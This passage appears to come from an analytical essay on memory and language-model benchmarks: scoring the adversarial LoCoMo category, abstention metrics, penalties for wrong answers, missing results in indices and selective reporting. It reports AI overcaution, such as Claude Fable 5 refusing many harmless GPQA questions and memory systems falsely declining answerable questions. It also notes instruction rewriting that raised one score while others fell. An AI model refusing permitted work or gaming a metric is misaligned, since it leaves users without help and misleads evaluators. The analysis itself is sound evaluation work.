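NMAFC leads by 6.8 points on the usual four categories and by 2.0 on all five. Edogun and colleagues tested both leads using only the questions that exactly one system got right. On the four categories, NMAFC got 238 of these right and the other system got 133, a split that would almost never happen by chance if the systems were equally good. On all five, the counts were 276 and 236, and equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 8.5 per cent of the time. The five-category result therefore leaves some doubt about whether NMAFC is better.

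The researchers give both totals throughout, explaining that "a category is not excludable on the grounds that we lose it". If they had followed the usual convention, readers would have seen only the 6.8 points.

The break-even formula shows how much the fifth category would have to count for RAG to draw level. With the other four categories at their original proportions,

$$u = \frac{6.8}{6.8 + 14.6} \approx 0.32.$$

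The category makes up 22.5 per cent of the questions, so NMAFC keeps its lead, but RAG would lead if the share were a third. If the other four categories had equal weights, the break-even share would be higher, about 42 per cent, because NMAFC's big lead on temporal questions would count for more.

NMAFC's overall result also depends on its lead in the temporal category. Without that category, RAG would be ahead by 2.5 points on the remaining four, including the adversarial one. NMAFC does well on temporal questions because it works out dates when it stores a fact. When someone says they painted a sunrise last year, it stores 2022, whereas RAG may find the original message and answer "last year". This is an advantage for users who often ask when things happened. Other users may gain little from NMAFC beyond shorter prompts, since it retrieves about a third less text than RAG.

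### What "correct" may mean in the fifth category

Edogun and colleagues likely made a mistake in how they marked the fifth category. They state that its questions are answerable and that the reference answers are ordinary statements, often long ones. But according to Tanguturi, the reference field is empty for 444 of these questions. The study's reference answers must therefore have come from elsewhere, and they look like the wrong answers that the questions were designed to draw out.

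One question asks what Melanie is excited about in her adoption process, and the reference answer is "creating a family for kids who need one". But in the dataset's own summary of that conversation, Caroline starts looking into adoption agencies, so the answer would make sense for a question about her. Someone seems to have taken an answerable question, changed the name and kept the old answer to mislead the model being tested.

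A second clue is that Edogun and colleagues quote "self-care is important" as a reference answer from the fifth category, while Tanguturi quotes it as one from the fourth. This would happen if a fifth-category question were a copy of a fourth-category one with the speakers swapped.

The marks also fit this explanation. When asked about a camping trip, NMAFC replied that Caroline did not go camping with her family, and the judge marked this wrong because the reference answer described hiking and roasting marshmallows. The judge also marked NMAFC wrong for answering that no information was available on what Jon's tattoo symbolises, but gave RAG credit for an answer about freedom and dancing.

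This remains an inference until someone checks which field of the dataset the references came from. If it is right, a "correct" mark in this category usually means that the system answered as if the false premise were true. RAG's 50.4 per cent would then be a worse result than NMAFC's 35.9, and the 14.6-point deficit would not be evidence against NMAFC.

It wouldn't show that NMAFC is good at spotting false premises, either. On the adoption question, NMAFC accepted the premise and gave a different wrong answer. The researchers found that NMAFC declined to answer 16.6 per cent of the fifth-category questions and RAG declined 16.8 per cent. If those were the only correct responses, both systems would score badly in this category, with almost the same result, and NMAFC's lead on all five categories would be about 5.2 points instead of 2.0. A better rule would also give credit for replies that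 correct the premise, like the one about the camping trip, so the true lead could be somewhat different.

Edogun and colleagues explain the deficit differently, arguing that NMAFC keeps the facts but discards the wording, so it scores lower when the reference is a long phrase. They found some support for this in the other four categories, where NMAFC leads by 9.6 points when the reference has one or two words and trails by 3.1 when it has nine or more, though the 3.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results from the fifth category can't separate the two explanations, because sharing many words with the reference there may only mean repeating the bait.

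### Errors in the other four categories

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 errors, or 6.4 per cent, in the answer key for the 1,540 questions that most papers do count. For example, the key names a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation calls it only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. In another case the key gives the wrong day for "last Saturday", so a system that works out the date correctly loses the mark.

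Another 24 of the errors attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that carefully tracks who said what will contradict the answer key on these questions. If many fifth-category questions do rely on swapped speakers, excluding that category also removes questions where such tracking would have earned credit.

Penfield Labs estimates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6 per cent. Zep now claims 94.7 per cent, or about 82 failures in 1,540 questions. It must therefore have received credit for at least 17 of the 99 faulty questions, unless the audit was wrong about some of them. A lenient judge could be the reason. The auditors wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question, and the judge used in published evaluations accepted 62.81 per cent of them. It rejected most answers with wrong names or dates but often accepted vague ones.

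Errors in the answer key matter more as scores approach the maximum. In Zep's 2026 comparison, Zep leads Mem0 by 94.7 to 91.6, a gap of about 48 questions. The audit found twice that many errors.

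## How to score questions that should not be answered

Unanswerable questions are hard to combine with others in an average because a system can score 100 per cent on them by declining every question, which earns it zero on the rest. A system that never declines scores zero on the unanswerable questions, however good its other answers are. Adding the category to a composite can therefore mislead readers as badly as dropping it.

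The invented benchmark has 600 factual, 300 reasoning and 100 unanswerable questions. Suppose system C declines every question, while system D answers every question and gets half of the factual questions and 30 per cent of the reasoning questions right. With 390 correct answers, D leads on the micro average by 39 per cent to 10 per cent, but C leads on the macro average by 33.3 per cent to 26.7 per cent.

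A high score on unanswerable questions can offset low scores on the other categories. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) tested small language models on LoCoMo, whose fifth category contains unanswerable questions. Most answers were scored by the words they shared with the reference answer, but in the fifth category any reply containing "no information available" received full marks. One setup with Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.6 on the fifth category and between 5 and 18 on each of the other four. Llama 3.2-3B, with the whole conversation in its prompt, scored 25.9 on the fifth and between 13 and 39 on the others. Their macro averages over all five categories are almost the same, 27.1 for Qwen and 27.5 for Llama, but over the four answerable categories Llama averages 27.9 and Qwen 10.0.

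### Precision, recall and false declines

One way to separate good judgement from blanket caution is to treat declining as a yes-or-no decision that the system makes on every question. Suppose a benchmark has $U$ unanswerable and $A$ answerable questions, and the system declines $u$ of the first kind and $a$ of the second. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{u}{u+a}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{u}{U}, \qquad \text{false-decline rate} = \frac{a}{A}.$$

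Precision is the share of the system's declines that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it declined. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

so it is low if either is low. System C has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 10, an F1 of 18 and a false-decline rate of 100.

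Precision and F1 depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. On LoCoMo, where 446 of the 1,986 questions are unanswerable, a system that always declined would have an F1 of 37. On an evenly split test, its F1 would be 67. Recall and the false-decline rate don't depend on the mix, because each uses only one kind of question. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, reports its main rates as correct abstentions out of the 300 and attempted answers out of the 700.

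The evaluator also has to decide what counts as declining. If someone asks when Melanie visited Paris, a system might reply that the conversation doesn't mention a visit, or that Melanie has never been there. *DeclineCraft* accepts only the first reply as a correct abstention. A more lenient rule would also accept the second, which is reasonable if the conversation shows that she never went, but not if it leaves the question open, because the system would then have invented the denial.

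### What the rates show about memory systems

In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) counted how often three memory systems refused to answer questions on the full LoCoMo benchmark. REMem is their own system, and Graphiti is the open-source graph software behind Zep. The false-decline rates below are calculated from the number of refusals and the precision.

| System | Refusals | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | False-decline rate (%) |
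|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMem | 344 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| Graphiti | 954 | 38.9 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 37.9 |
| Mem0 | 90 | 40.0 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

Graphiti has the best recall, but it achieved this by refusing almost half of all the questions, including about 583 that had answers. Mem0 has nearly the same precision even though it refused less than a tenth as often, so precision alone would make two very different systems look alike.

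F1 is flawed too, because it gives no credit for attempting an answerable question. Mem0 scores 13.5, well below the 37 that a system would get by always declining, even though Mem0 does try to answer questions. Reports should therefore include the false-decline rate with F1, and preferably the accuracy on answerable questions.

*DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these for ten systems, including the paper's own, also called DISCERN. Six of the ten are below. Accuracy is the macro average over LoCoMo's four answerable categories.

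| System | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Recall (%) | False-decline rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 66.3 | 77.2 | 3.2 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph memory) | 63.8 | 71.7 | 1.9 |
| RAG with repeated searches | 39.7 | 78.0 | 3.1 |
| RAG, search by meaning | 31.2 | 97.5 | 34.2 |
| RAG, search by keyword | 23.7 | 98.2 | 45.3 |
| Mem0 | 13.9 | 97.1 | 52.1 |

Seven of the nine systems compared with DISCERN have false-decline rates between 34 and 68 per cent. They also have the seven highest recall scores, while the three systems most accurate on answerable questions have the three lowest recall scores. If the researchers had published recall as the score for the fifth category, keyword search would have ranked first and DISCERN ninth.

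The mix of questions also affects how often a refusal is correct. When the system that searches by meaning declined to answer, it was right 45 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of a user's questions were unanswerable and the system behaved the same way, that share would fall to 13 per cent, and most of its refusals would annoy the user by rejecting answerable questions.

Ahuja and colleagues also built their own benchmark, with 210 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions about sales conversations. They tested a version of DISCERN that had only one turn to search its memory. It scored 33 per cent overall, or about 103 correct responses, and 100 of those were refusals of the unanswerable questions. With eight turns, it scored 89 per cent.

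Mem0 declined 4.5 per cent of LoCoMo questions in Shu and colleagues' REMem study and about 62 per cent in Ahuja and colleagues' DISCERN study. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because the DISCERN judges also counted clarifying questions and corrected premises as declines. A bigger factor is probably the language model that wrote the answers, which was GPT-4.1-mini in the REMem study and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the DISCERN study. Shu and colleagues found that Mem0 discards most of the statements it extracts, and when the memory holds little relevant information, one model may guess where another declines. A false-decline rate therefore applies to a memory system paired with a particular model, and it may not hold for a customer who uses a different model.

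### Two rankings that depend on the fifth category

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, used a method called OPSD to train a language model to store a user's history in its parameters, so that it can answer without looking anything up. A system with a text store can search it and find that a fact is missing, but a model can't search its parameters this way, and it tends to make up a plausible answer. The researchers therefore added a verification step that compares the model's answer with a text store and, if the store doesn't support the answer, writes a new one from the retrieved text.

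On LoCoMo, OPSD scored 46.9 per cent overall, and a model that read extracted facts as text scored 46.4. Verification raised OPSD's score to 60.4. The middle column below is estimated from the category sizes of the full benchmark, although the study covered only 1,586 questions.

| System | Overall (%) | Four answerable categories (%, estimate) | Adversarial category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts as text | 46.4 | 58.8 | 3.4 |
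| OPSD | 46.9 | 58.8 | 10.6 |
| OPSD with verification | 60.4 | 56.3 | 73.1 |

The adversarial category accounts for the whole improvement. Verification lowers the score in the other four categories, by between 1.0 point on single-hop questions and 4.9 on multi-hop ones, although Fang and colleagues write that it doesn't hurt the categories OPSD already handles. Without the adversarial category, the verified version would rank last of these three. That ranking would be a poor guide for most buyers, since a drop of about 2.5 points on the other four seems acceptable for a system that usually admits when it doesn't know. But some of the lost answers may be false declines, and the false-decline rate would show how many.

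An experiment on another memory benchmark, HaluMem, shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers trained a model with and without examples of refusing to answer. On questions about facts the user had never mentioned, it scored 88.4 per cent with the examples and 0.8 per cent without them. Leaving the examples out lowered its overall score from 39.5 to 23.6, but raised its accuracy on the remaining questions from about 24 to 31 per cent. An evaluator who excluded the unanswerable questions would therefore have preferred the model that almost never declines to answer.

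The second ranking comes from *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its main table covers LoCoMo's first four categories. A separate table covers the fifth, using a prompt to mark whether the system recognised that the question had no answer. These are four of the seven systems in the paper, all using the language model Qwen3-30B. The last column pools the results from both tables.

| System | Categories 1 to 4 (%) | Fifth category (%) | All 1,986 questions (%) |
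|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 84.2 | 19.7 | 69.7 |
| MemForest | 84.1 | 35.9 | 73.3 |
| Zep, run locally | 76.8 | 11.4 | 62.1 |
| MemoryOS | 68.3 | 44.8 | 63.0 |

MemForest and EverMemOS are practically tied on the first four categories, and adding the fifth puts MemForest 3.5 points ahead. Adding it also moves MemoryOS from 8 points behind Zep to slightly ahead. But the order doesn't always change. With the model Gemma 4 12B, EverMemOS leads MemForest by 5.9 points on the first four categories and trails by only 1.1 on the fifth, so it stays ahead on the whole benchmark.

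Because the main table is separate, readers can also put an upper limit on how much of the fifth-category score comes from blanket caution. MemForest answered 84.1 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, so it can have falsely declined at most 15.9 per cent of them. For MemoryOS the limit is 31.7 per cent. Its high score on the fifth category may partly come from excessive caution, but it is far from declining every question.

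### The case for leaving the category out

Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, argues that the fifth category, questions that should not be answered, should stay out of the total because the usual marking rule rewards systems for losing information. The study compares ways of shortening a long conversation to fit a model's prompt. The crudest, truncation, keeps only the opening session and the most recent messages. It answered only 17.1 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, but scored between 72 and 86 per cent on the fifth category, depending on the conversation. Its pooled score was 30.5 per cent, and more than half of its correct marks came from saying that no information was available.

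Other studies support this concern. When Fang and colleagues repeated their HaluMem questions 100 sessions later, OPSD's overall accuracy had dropped from 59.9 to 32.6 per cent, while its score on questions about unrecorded facts had risen from 81.7 to 88.1. The same pattern can appear without any loss of stored information. Terranova and colleagues let GPT-4o mini rewrite its own instructions after seeing its mistakes. Its adversarial score rose from 84.3 to 93.1 and its multi-hop score fell from 31.8 to 13.2, although the stored conversation was the same before and after.

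So Kyrkewood is right that a high score in this category is weak evidence of good memory. That is a good reason to keep the score out of a total that readers will take as a measure of memory, but not to leave it out of the results. (Kyrkewood gives the range for truncation in an appendix.) A reader who sees 17 per cent for answerable questions next to roughly 77 per cent for unanswerable ones won't think that truncation is a good memory system. A system that has thrown away the relevant message ought to say that it doesn't know. It already loses marks for the missing message in the answerable categories, and inventing an answer would make things worse for the user.

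If the evaluator reports only the answerable categories, two systems with the same accuracy look equally good even if one declines unanswerable questions and the other makes up answers. Reporting unanswerable questions as a separate category shows this difference without letting refusals make up for lost information. This works best alongside the false-decline rate, the share of answerable questions a system declines, because low accuracy on those questions can come from wrong answers as well as refusals.

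An evaluator who wants a single score can use a rule that gives no credit for always declining or never declining. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answer options of several multiple-choice questions and removes some of the correct options. A model gets credit for a group only if it matches every remaining answer to its question and declines every question whose answer is missing. Either policy therefore scores zero on a group that contains both kinds of question. The rule is very strict. Of the eleven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 30 per cent, and five scored zero.

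### Penalties for wrong answers

Tests of general language models have mixed answerable and unanswerable questions for years. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test released in 2018, made the format popular by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing set of answerable ones. In many factuality tests from 2025 and 2026, however, every question has an answer, but the model may not know it and has to decide whether to guess.

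Plain accuracy gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the reference descriptions 38.8 per cent of the time. But Llama made things up in 30.0 per cent of its answers and Gemma in 58.7 per cent, because Llama declined far more often.

The usual remedy is to subtract something for each wrong answer. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions correctly and a share $i$ incorrectly, its score with a penalty of $\lambda$ is

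$$c - \lambda\, i,$$

and declining neither gains nor loses anything. The penalty determines when guessing pays. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from giving it, which is above zero when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for assistants that answer from a company's documents, which sets the threshold at 80 per cent.

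*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1 in a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at the time, 39 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest penalised score, 4.8, because it made fewer mistakes. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

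Scores have risen a great deal since then, but the choice of penalty still decides which model leads. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, is 11 per cent. Together these figures imply that Carbon gets about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong. Other penalties would give these scores:

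| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 80% | -20 | 40 |

Fable leads when the penalty is below about 0.54, and Carbon leads when it is higher. With a penalty of 4, Fable would score worse than a model that never answered anything. That may be a little unfair to Fable, because the test instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident but don't mention a penalty of 4. Fable might decline more often if they did.

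*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) rescored some of the original AA-Omniscience results in a similar way and found that the informative reversals also happened at penalties below 1. According to the paper, some reversal is mathematically certain when two models have different error rates, because their scores fall at different speeds as the penalty rises. As with category weights, a reversal matters only if it happens at a penalty somebody might choose, and penalties on both sides of 0.54 seem reasonable. Someone who checks every answer loses little from a wrong one and may prefer Fable, while someone who acts on the answers without checking them should probably prefer Carbon.

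The hallucination rate is useful alongside accuracy but misleading on its own. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1 per cent. A model that size knows few of the answers, so it presumably declined nearly every question. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic and English models, avoids this problem with a chart that has knowledge on one axis and the tendency to abstain instead of guessing on the other. A model that always declined would appear at the top left, where readers could see that it scored zero for knowledge.

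### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Safety tests have the same problem. A model that refused every request would get the top grade on a benchmark such as AILuminate, because it would never give an unsafe response. An evaluator therefore also has to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how much over-refusal a composite can hide. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran Claude Fable 5 with an optional fallback that sends refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93.18 per cent and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56 per cent and Fable came 94th. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37 per cent of these harmless exam questions. The overall Vals Index fell only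 from 75.14 to 74.92, presumably because few of its tasks are in the fields where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Both GPQA scores are useful. The higher one approximates the performance a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the lower one may be closer to what a chemist gets using Fable alone. But neither measures how many dangerous requests the safeguards stop, and without that number nobody can tell whether the safeguards are too strict.

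Suppose one science request in a thousand is harmful. A strict safeguard refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and 38 per cent of harmless ones, while a milder safeguard refuses 95 per cent and 2 per cent. All these figures are invented. Out of 100,000 requests, the strict safeguard lets through one harmful request and the milder one lets through five, but the strict one also refuses about 36,000 more harmless requests. Those extra refusals could be justified if any of the four additional harmful requests might help someone make a biological weapon, but they would be far too many if the worst outcome were a ruined school experiment.

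## How missing benchmark results affect an overall index

An overall index is a composite score whose parts are whole benchmarks. A model tested on one benchmark normally answers all of its questions, but hardly any model has a result on every benchmark in a large index. Some results are missing because the benchmark is newer than the model or costs too much to run. Others may be missing because the developer ran the test and withheld a score it disliked. Outsiders usually can't tell why a result is missing.

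In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a table of public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but could fill only 23.3 per cent of it. Before they removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, the table was 7.6 per cent full.

### Leaving out a weak result

Suppose an index has four benchmarks with equal weight, and two invented models would score as follows:

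| Benchmark | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82 | 78 |
| Coding | 70 | 66 |
| Science | 76 | 72 |
| Long documents | 32 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 69 |

With all results included, F leads by 4 points. If E's developer withholds the long-document result and the index averages only the available scores, E gets 76 and leads by 7.

Withholding a below-average result raises the average, just as dropping a below-average category does. A developer who cared only about the average could keep withholding the lowest remaining score. E's developer would get the highest average, 82, by publishing only the mathematics result.

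Averaging the available scores also favours models with results on easy benchmarks, even when nobody has withheld results. Some published composites use only the available scores. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, covers 288 models and scores each one only on the benchmarks for which it has a result, without filling in missing scores.

### Remedies and their assumptions

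Here is what some common remedies do when E's long-document result is missing:

| Rule | E | F | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | 76 | 69 | E, by 7 |
| Use only benchmarks that both models have | 76 | 72 | E, by 4 |
| Count the missing result as zero | 57 | 69 | F, by 12 |
| Estimate it from E's other results | 73 | 69 | E, by 4 |

An index can require full coverage, so that a model with three of four results gets no total until its developer publishes the fourth. This is the safest rule, but few models would qualify if the list of benchmarks were long. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the largest group of models with results on every benchmark in a set has 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven and six for 13.

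Dropping the incomplete benchmark for everyone is easier, and works well if the gaps are accidental. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, is missing 1.15 per cent of its outputs, mostly from two of its 18 models. Rescoring with only the scenarios that every model completed changed the positions of seven models in the middle of the ranking, all within their published margins of error. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. For E and F, though, dropping the incomplete benchmark removes the one on which E is weak.

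Counting a missing result as zero removes the incentive to withhold it, because no published percentage can be lower. It also assumes that the model would have scored zero on every missing test. That may be acceptable in a competition where all entrants could take every test, but it would penalize a model for being older than the benchmark.

Estimating missing scores is fairer to old models, but the estimates can be far off. E is 4 points ahead of F on each of the other benchmarks, so a simple estimate of E's long-document score is 64, twice the true figure. Better methods use scores from many models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first estimate a score from the model's general level and the benchmark's. They then adjust it using two patterns learned from the whole table, because some models do better or worse on particular benchmarks than those levels would suggest. When they hid known scores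 at random, half of the estimates were within 4.6 points of the true scores. In the completed tables, 92.1 per cent of pairs of models were in the right order on a benchmark, allowing a five-point margin.

That is impressive for a table with so many gaps, but the hidden scores had all been published, so the test can't show how well the method recovers scores that developers withheld because they were unusually bad. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) acknowledges that its method assumes results are "missing at random", as many gap-filling methods do. This means the chance that a result is missing may depend on the results we have but, once those are accounted for, not on the missing result itself. E's developer breaks this assumption by withholding a score because it is 32.

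*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to correct for selective reporting with a method from economics that models both the score and the chance of it being reported. Eight of 13 fits to public benchmark results ended at the limit of what the method allows, which is a sign of failure. Some of the others suggested opposite biases, with values of 0.87 for an image-recognition benchmark and -0.90 for machine translation on a scale from -1 to 1. The method needs something that affects whether developers report a result but not the score, such as a conference's page limit. Without it, researchers can't tell from the data whether a model is weak or its developer reported results selectively.

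Ranks have a similar problem. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) fill a gap by giving equal weight to every position the missing system could have taken. They then apply the Borda count, which adds up how many rivals each system beats. With only two models, E would get half a win for long documents, so it would lead by 3.5 wins to 0.5 instead of 3 to 1. Himmi and colleagues found their rankings more stable than those from averaging the available scores, but they too removed scores at random.

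An index's publisher can also leave the missing score blank and report the lowest and highest possible averages. E's average over all four benchmarks must be between 57 and 82, depending on the missing score. F's 69 is inside that range, so the published results don't show which model leads. The publisher could find out by running the long-document test on E, if it has access to the model.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

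Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates how hard each test was and how able each student is at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score for general ability, applies this to models and benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, as a fraction of full marks, is

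$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, and says little about models far above or below it.

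The fit adjusts for benchmark difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 120 and 150, and each of two models has a result on only one of them. The model that scores 88 per cent on the easier benchmark has an estimated capability of 140, while the model that scores 50 per cent on the harder one has 150. Averaging the available scores would put the first model 38 points ahead.

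Comparing models that took different benchmarks depends on other models having taken both, because their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjusting for guessing and known errors, because very low and very high scores give little information. It sets the index's scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90 per cent interval.

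Item response theory removes one reason to withhold results. The formula predicts a low score on a benchmark that is hard for everyone, so a developer gains little by leaving that score out. But leaving out a score that is low for a model of that ability still raises the estimate. Suppose E and F's four benchmarks all had the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1, and both values were known. A least-squares fit would put E 1.8 points below F using all four results, but 3.5 points above F without the long-document score. The interval around E's estimate wouldn't reflect the omission, because it accounts for random variation in the scores but not for a developer's choice of which to publish.

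Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick favourable results, and reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Its *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks in an index that covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of them, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting probably affects the estimates for recent models less than those for old ones.

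Epoch's rules introduce a different kind of selection. When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark. This is reasonable for estimating a model's best performance, but it gives models with more runs more chances to score well by luck.

The formula uses a single number for a model's ability, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call a simplification in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the approach. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a Claude model has no GeoBench result, its estimated ability is likely to be too high, regardless of why the result is missing.

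### What the correlations support

The best argument for a single index is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and mathematics were separate abilities, the correlation between categories would be much lower. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor explains 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which also supports a single index.

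These results justify using an index to sort models into rough levels of ability, or to follow progress after individual benchmarks have become too easy. They also explain why estimates of missing scores are often close. But a correlation of 0.73 leaves plenty of room for disagreement about particular models. If scores on both benchmarks follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 77 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. Guessing would get half of them right. The agreement depends heavily on how far apart the models are:

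| Gap on the first benchmark (in standard deviations) | Chance of the same order on the second (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 65 |
| 1 | 79 |
| 2 | 94 |

A buyer's choice between two leading models usually falls in the first or second row. An index built from many benchmarks predicts better than a single benchmark, and the median correlation between ECI and its own benchmarks is 0.90. These correlations are partly circular because each benchmark helps determine the index. Even so, the lowest is only 0.46.

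The published correlations also mix old and new models. In Epoch AI's data, one benchmark has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would rank the newer of those two higher, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares models within shorter periods. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, so the fall could be chance, though it is also what one would expect if developers now specialise more.

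An index is even weaker evidence about behaviour it doesn't test. High correlations between mathematics, coding and science scores don't show whether a model will admit that a document lacks the answer. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed, the five benchmarks with the weakest links to general ability include a safety benchmark and FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. These links are positive, though uncertain because the table is sparse. A user who cares about either behaviour should still look for a direct test of it.

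### What developers choose to publish

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2 per cent were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the releases.

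This makes comparison difficult, but it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, which are technical documents that often contain further scores. A company selling a coding model also has an innocent reason to highlight coding tests.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked whether four developers' documents reported results on seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information from anywhere in a long text. None of the 28 possible results was in the main tables for the released products, although four appeared elsewhere, for example in experiments on a smaller model. The main tables did include 20 of the 28 possible results for seven agent and coding benchmarks. A buyer who needs a model to read long contracts would learn little from those tables. The audit can't show whether the missing scores were poor or the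 developers simply thought the tests were outdated.

More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Each version's rating is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest of many ratings tends to be too high.

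In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097.

The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation's result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that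 any developer could submit several versions. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena is defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in it.

The operators are right that the 17-point gap is unremarkable, because the margins, about 21 points either way, overlap. But a developer who can choose between ratings benefits from such variation. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high on average, before any new votes. That is less than the simulation's 50 points and more than the operators' 11, which probably assumes more votes per model.

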